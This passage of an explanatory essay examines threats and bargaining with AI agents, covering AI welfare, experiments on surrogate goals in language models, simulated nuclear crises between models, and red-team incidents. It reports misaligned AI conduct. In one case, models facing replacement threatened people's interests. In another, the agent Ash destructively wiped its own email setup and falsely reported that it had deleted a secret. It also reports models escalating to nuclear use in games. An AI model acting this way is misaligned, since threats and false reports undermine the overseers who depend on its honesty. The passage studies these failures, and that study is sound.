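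Copies also give information to the target of a threat. Bostrom and Shulman note that copies provide large amounts of data for predicting how such agents behave. The householder could only guess whether the man on the porch would carry out his threat, but a firm could put a hundred copies of its agent in the same situation and count how many did. The count would mislead the firm if the agent could tell a test from a real situation.

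A firm that runs many copies of an agent has more reason to refuse a demand from one of them. Suppose one copy demands $500, and refusing would cost the firm $800 on average. The firm would pay if it expected no further demands. But if paying would lead ten other copies to make the same demand, giving in to them all would cost $5,500 in total. Refusing every demand would cost less as long as no more than five of the other copies still made the threat.

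### When the target cares about the agent

Bostrom and Shulman argue that if AIs have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, the people who create them have a duty to consider their welfare. They say it is not obvious whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to any degree. Someone who accepts the duty but doubts that it applies to a particular agent would give that agent's losses less weight.

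The householder counted the injury to the man on the porch as a loss of $100. If the man were an artificial agent, and the householder thought there was a 5 per cent chance that it could suffer, the same injury would count as a loss of $5. If there were also an even chance that the agent would injure itself, the householder would pay only $2.50 to prevent it.

An agent cannot easily remove this doubt by behaving as if it were in pain. Bostrom and Shulman describe how a simple learning program could control a virtual animal that cradles an injured limb and seeks out virtual painkillers. The program would meet most of the behavioural criteria researchers use to identify pain in animals, yet it might lack some internal feature that matters. A company could also profit by building agents that only appear to suffer, so a customer who saw an agent act distressed would have reason to suspect its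 maker of faking the distress.

Even a target that is sure the agent matters may not know what would harm it. What is good for an AI can be very different from what is good for a person, and deletion may do an agent little harm if someone keeps a copy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of early AIs so that people can compensate them later for restrictions imposed for public safety. An owner who did this could refuse an agent's demand and still care about its welfare.

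A saved copy offers less protection against a threat to suffer, because restoring it does not undo suffering that has already happened. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience, so an agent with more computing power could make a larger threat. If it could run a thousand suffering copies of itself, the doubtful householder's $2.50 would become $2,500. They also think regulators may need to monitor harms that take place entirely inside an AI, which would make this kind of threat harder to carry out.

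Threatening to harm itself gives an AI little leverage through concern for its welfare while people doubt that AIs can suffer, but it would give more if that doubt faded. If society already protected AIs from mistreatment, they would have fewer genuine grievances to use in bargaining, though people might also care more when an AI threatened to harm itself.

### Making an agent care: surrogate goals

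Designers can also protect the people a target works for by giving it a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats towards a harmless loss. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term the following year in a blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, where he compared the added goal to a "honeypot".

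*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a dispute between two businesses. Alice threatens to spend $100 on ads attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an artificial agent that decides how to respond, and he instructs it to treat a threat by Alice to burn $100 of her own money exactly as it would treat the threat to run the ads. Alice can now make either threat with the same chance of success and at the same cost to herself. If she threatens to burn her money and the agent refuses, Bob loses nothing.

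Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob 10, the advertisements would cost him 25, and his agent gives in to 70 per cent of such threats. A threat to advertise costs Bob an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 25, or 14.5. A threat to burn money costs him an average of only 0.7 × 10, or 7. Alice still gets her way 70 per cent of the time and loses $100 otherwise, so she is no worse off. This makes the surrogate goal a safe Pareto improvement, like the safe forms of disarmament described earlier.

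The agent has to respond to the two threats equally. If it gave in to only half of the threats to burn money, Alice would go back to threatening advertisements. If it gave in to 90 per cent, Bob would lose 9 per threat instead of 7 and would probably receive more threats. Even if the agent responds equally, Alice has no reason to switch to threatening to burn money. Bob could encourage her to switch by making his agent slightly more stubborn about advertisements, but this could hurt him if Alice had not heard about the surrogate goal and threatened advertisements anyway.

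Without the surrogate goal, Alice's threat to burn her money would be useless. Bob's agent would not care about her loss and would lose nothing itself, so it should refuse even if it were certain she would do it. The surrogate goal adds an artificial *L* to the agent's side of the calculation. The threat works only because of this change to the agent, and it gives Alice no more leverage than she already had from threatening to advertise.

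In preliminary tests, Oesterheld and colleagues found that even strong language models without a surrogate goal often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones. Before they could test surrogate goals, they had to tell the models not to give in to pointless threats. They suggest that the models behave this way because the text they were trained on contains few such threats. If someone in a story threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread, the other person probably has a reason to mind. An agent might therefore win a concession by damaging itself simply because the target misjudges what the target itself has to lose.

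### Testing surrogate goals

For the main tests, Oesterheld and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they then checked and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled each model's response 20 times per threat and compared how often it gave in. They tried four methods:

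1. A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, taught a model to respond to threats to burn money as it had responded to harmful threats.
3. A program split the task into three separate requests. The model first decided whether a message contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as the corresponding harmful one, and finally responded to the rewritten version.
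4. The fourth method used the same three steps, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three-step methods keep the surrogate goal out of the final request. A model that knew it was facing a surrogate threat might refuse more often, because it would know that no real harm could follow.

| Method | Response to threats to burn money | Change in decisions about burning money without a threat | Scores on general ability tests |
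|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Poor match with response to harmful threats | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without | Fell substantially for some models |
| Fine-tuning | Best match | About 9 points | Little or no change |
| Three steps | Close match | 1 to 5 points | Little or no change |

The third column shows the approximate change in the probability that a model would intervene in 1,216 further scenarios, where it could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. For example, an artist might burn banknotes as a protest. A surrogate goal should not affect these decisions.

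The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on ability tests, mainly because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores held up, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and values. The three-step method caused the fewest problems because it leaves any message without a surrogate threat unchanged. Its main failure was with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite threats so often that the researchers had usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

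These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow a simple prompt better. The more important limitation is that the threats were fixed texts, with no agent playing Alice. The results therefore show that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that a threatener would choose the harmless one.

A threatener would first have to believe the surrogate goal was real, which raises the verification problems discussed in the previous section. Another of Baumann's posts, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds that the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is to the other. If Alice thinks Bob secretly fears the advertisements more than his agent's instructions suggest, she will keep threatening to use them. Alice must also really lose the money. If she could only pretend to burn it, a failed threat would cost her nothing and she could make as many as she liked.

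Some threats also have no obvious harmless equivalent. Bob could answer hostile advertisements with favourable ones, but the equivalent response to burnt money is unclear. A threat may involve a third party whom burning money would not affect. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* warns that AIs, or the people overseeing them, might make incompatible commitments before anyone adopts a surrogate goal. A target that never gives in has little use for a surrogate goal, since it already treats every threat the same way.

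### Threats between models in simulated crises

Surrogate goals work only if the target sometimes gives in. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found that three language models rarely gave in when they led rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and their developers have since replaced all three with newer ones. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

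On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided.

Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The opponent moved to a less aggressive action on the next turn after 77 of them (27 per cent). Models sometimes fought less aggressively, but none ever chose any of the eight options that involved making a concession, even when losing.

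The rules discouraged yielding because the side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In several scenarios, the leaders were also told that appearing weak would lose them allies or invite new challengers. In effect, both sides began with a penalty for backing down, which makes an impasse more likely in the bargaining models. It is also hard to tell how much the threats achieved without comparing these turns with similar ones on which nobody made a threat.

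The threats were only announcements. GPT-5.2's actions roughly matched its stated intentions 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to back them up. An opponent that ignored such threats was behaving much like the attacker who ignores a defender's promise to fight while the defender can still retreat across the bridge.

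No option in the games let a leader burn a bridge, waste money as a signal or harm only its own side, so the games provide very little evidence about whether self-damage would work. Escalation wore down both sides' forces, but as a consequence of fighting. The closest thing to a commitment device was the 5 to 15 per cent chance that a nuclear-level action would accidentally go further than the leader intended, much like Schelling's threats that leave something to chance. Opponents stepped down after only a quarter of the nuclear-level actions.

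Credible threats did not reliably lead to restraint either. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne argues that a reputation for restraint can be as believable as one for carrying out threats, but has the opposite effect on an aggressive opponent.

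With only one game of each kind, these differences could partly be due to chance. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, each of a set of nuclear policy questions five times. On questions about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of these questions. Models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games, but those games ran for many turns and rewarded escalation, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation.

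An unpredictable model is also difficult to threaten effectively, because a threatener who has seen it yield once cannot count on it to yield to the same threat again.

### Agents that have damaged themselves

In 2025, Anthropic tested models in fictional companies, and some that faced replacement threatened to harm other people's interests. Such threats differ from self-damage, although both can be a response to pressure.

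*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes cases of agents that damaged themselves. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in a group of agents that had their own email accounts, files and access to a chat server. One researcher told an agent named Ash a fictional password and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher pressed for a solution and twice confirmed the choice, Ash wiped its own email setup.

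This disabled Ash's email without protecting the secret, because the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash nevertheless reported that it had deleted the secret. Ash's owner had to reinstall the email software by hand, so the self-damage did burden someone else. But Ash had not demanded anything from the owner, who had no chance to prevent the loss by giving in.

In another case, a researcher complained that Ash had named him in a public post without his consent. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected this as inadequate and kept asking for more. Ash deleted several researchers' names from its memory files, agreed to leave the server and announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding. It refused to show the researcher its whole memory file and offered only a record of what it had removed. It also offered to delete the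 file, but later refused.

Here the concession was damage to the agent. The researcher gained leverage by claiming to be hurt, which Shapira and colleagues attribute to training that makes models responsive to people's distress. Such training gives an agent something like a high value of *a*, even though the agent has no surrogate goal and no proof that the distress is real. The same weakness might let one artificial agent extract concessions from another by claiming that it would suffer if refused. An agent would be less vulnerable if it could settle on a proportionate remedy, such as removing the name, and then refuse further demands.

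Ash also could not carry out its promises. It kept answering when new people spoke to it, and only an administrator could remove it from the server. When its owner told Ash that the server belonged to Ash and that it could throw out anyone who wanted it gone, Ash immediately agreed to stay.

No AI system in these incidents won a concession by damaging itself or threatening to. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not try to measure how often each kind occurred. Their cases therefore cannot show how an owner would respond to an agent that deliberately made such a threat, or whether a more capable agent would try.
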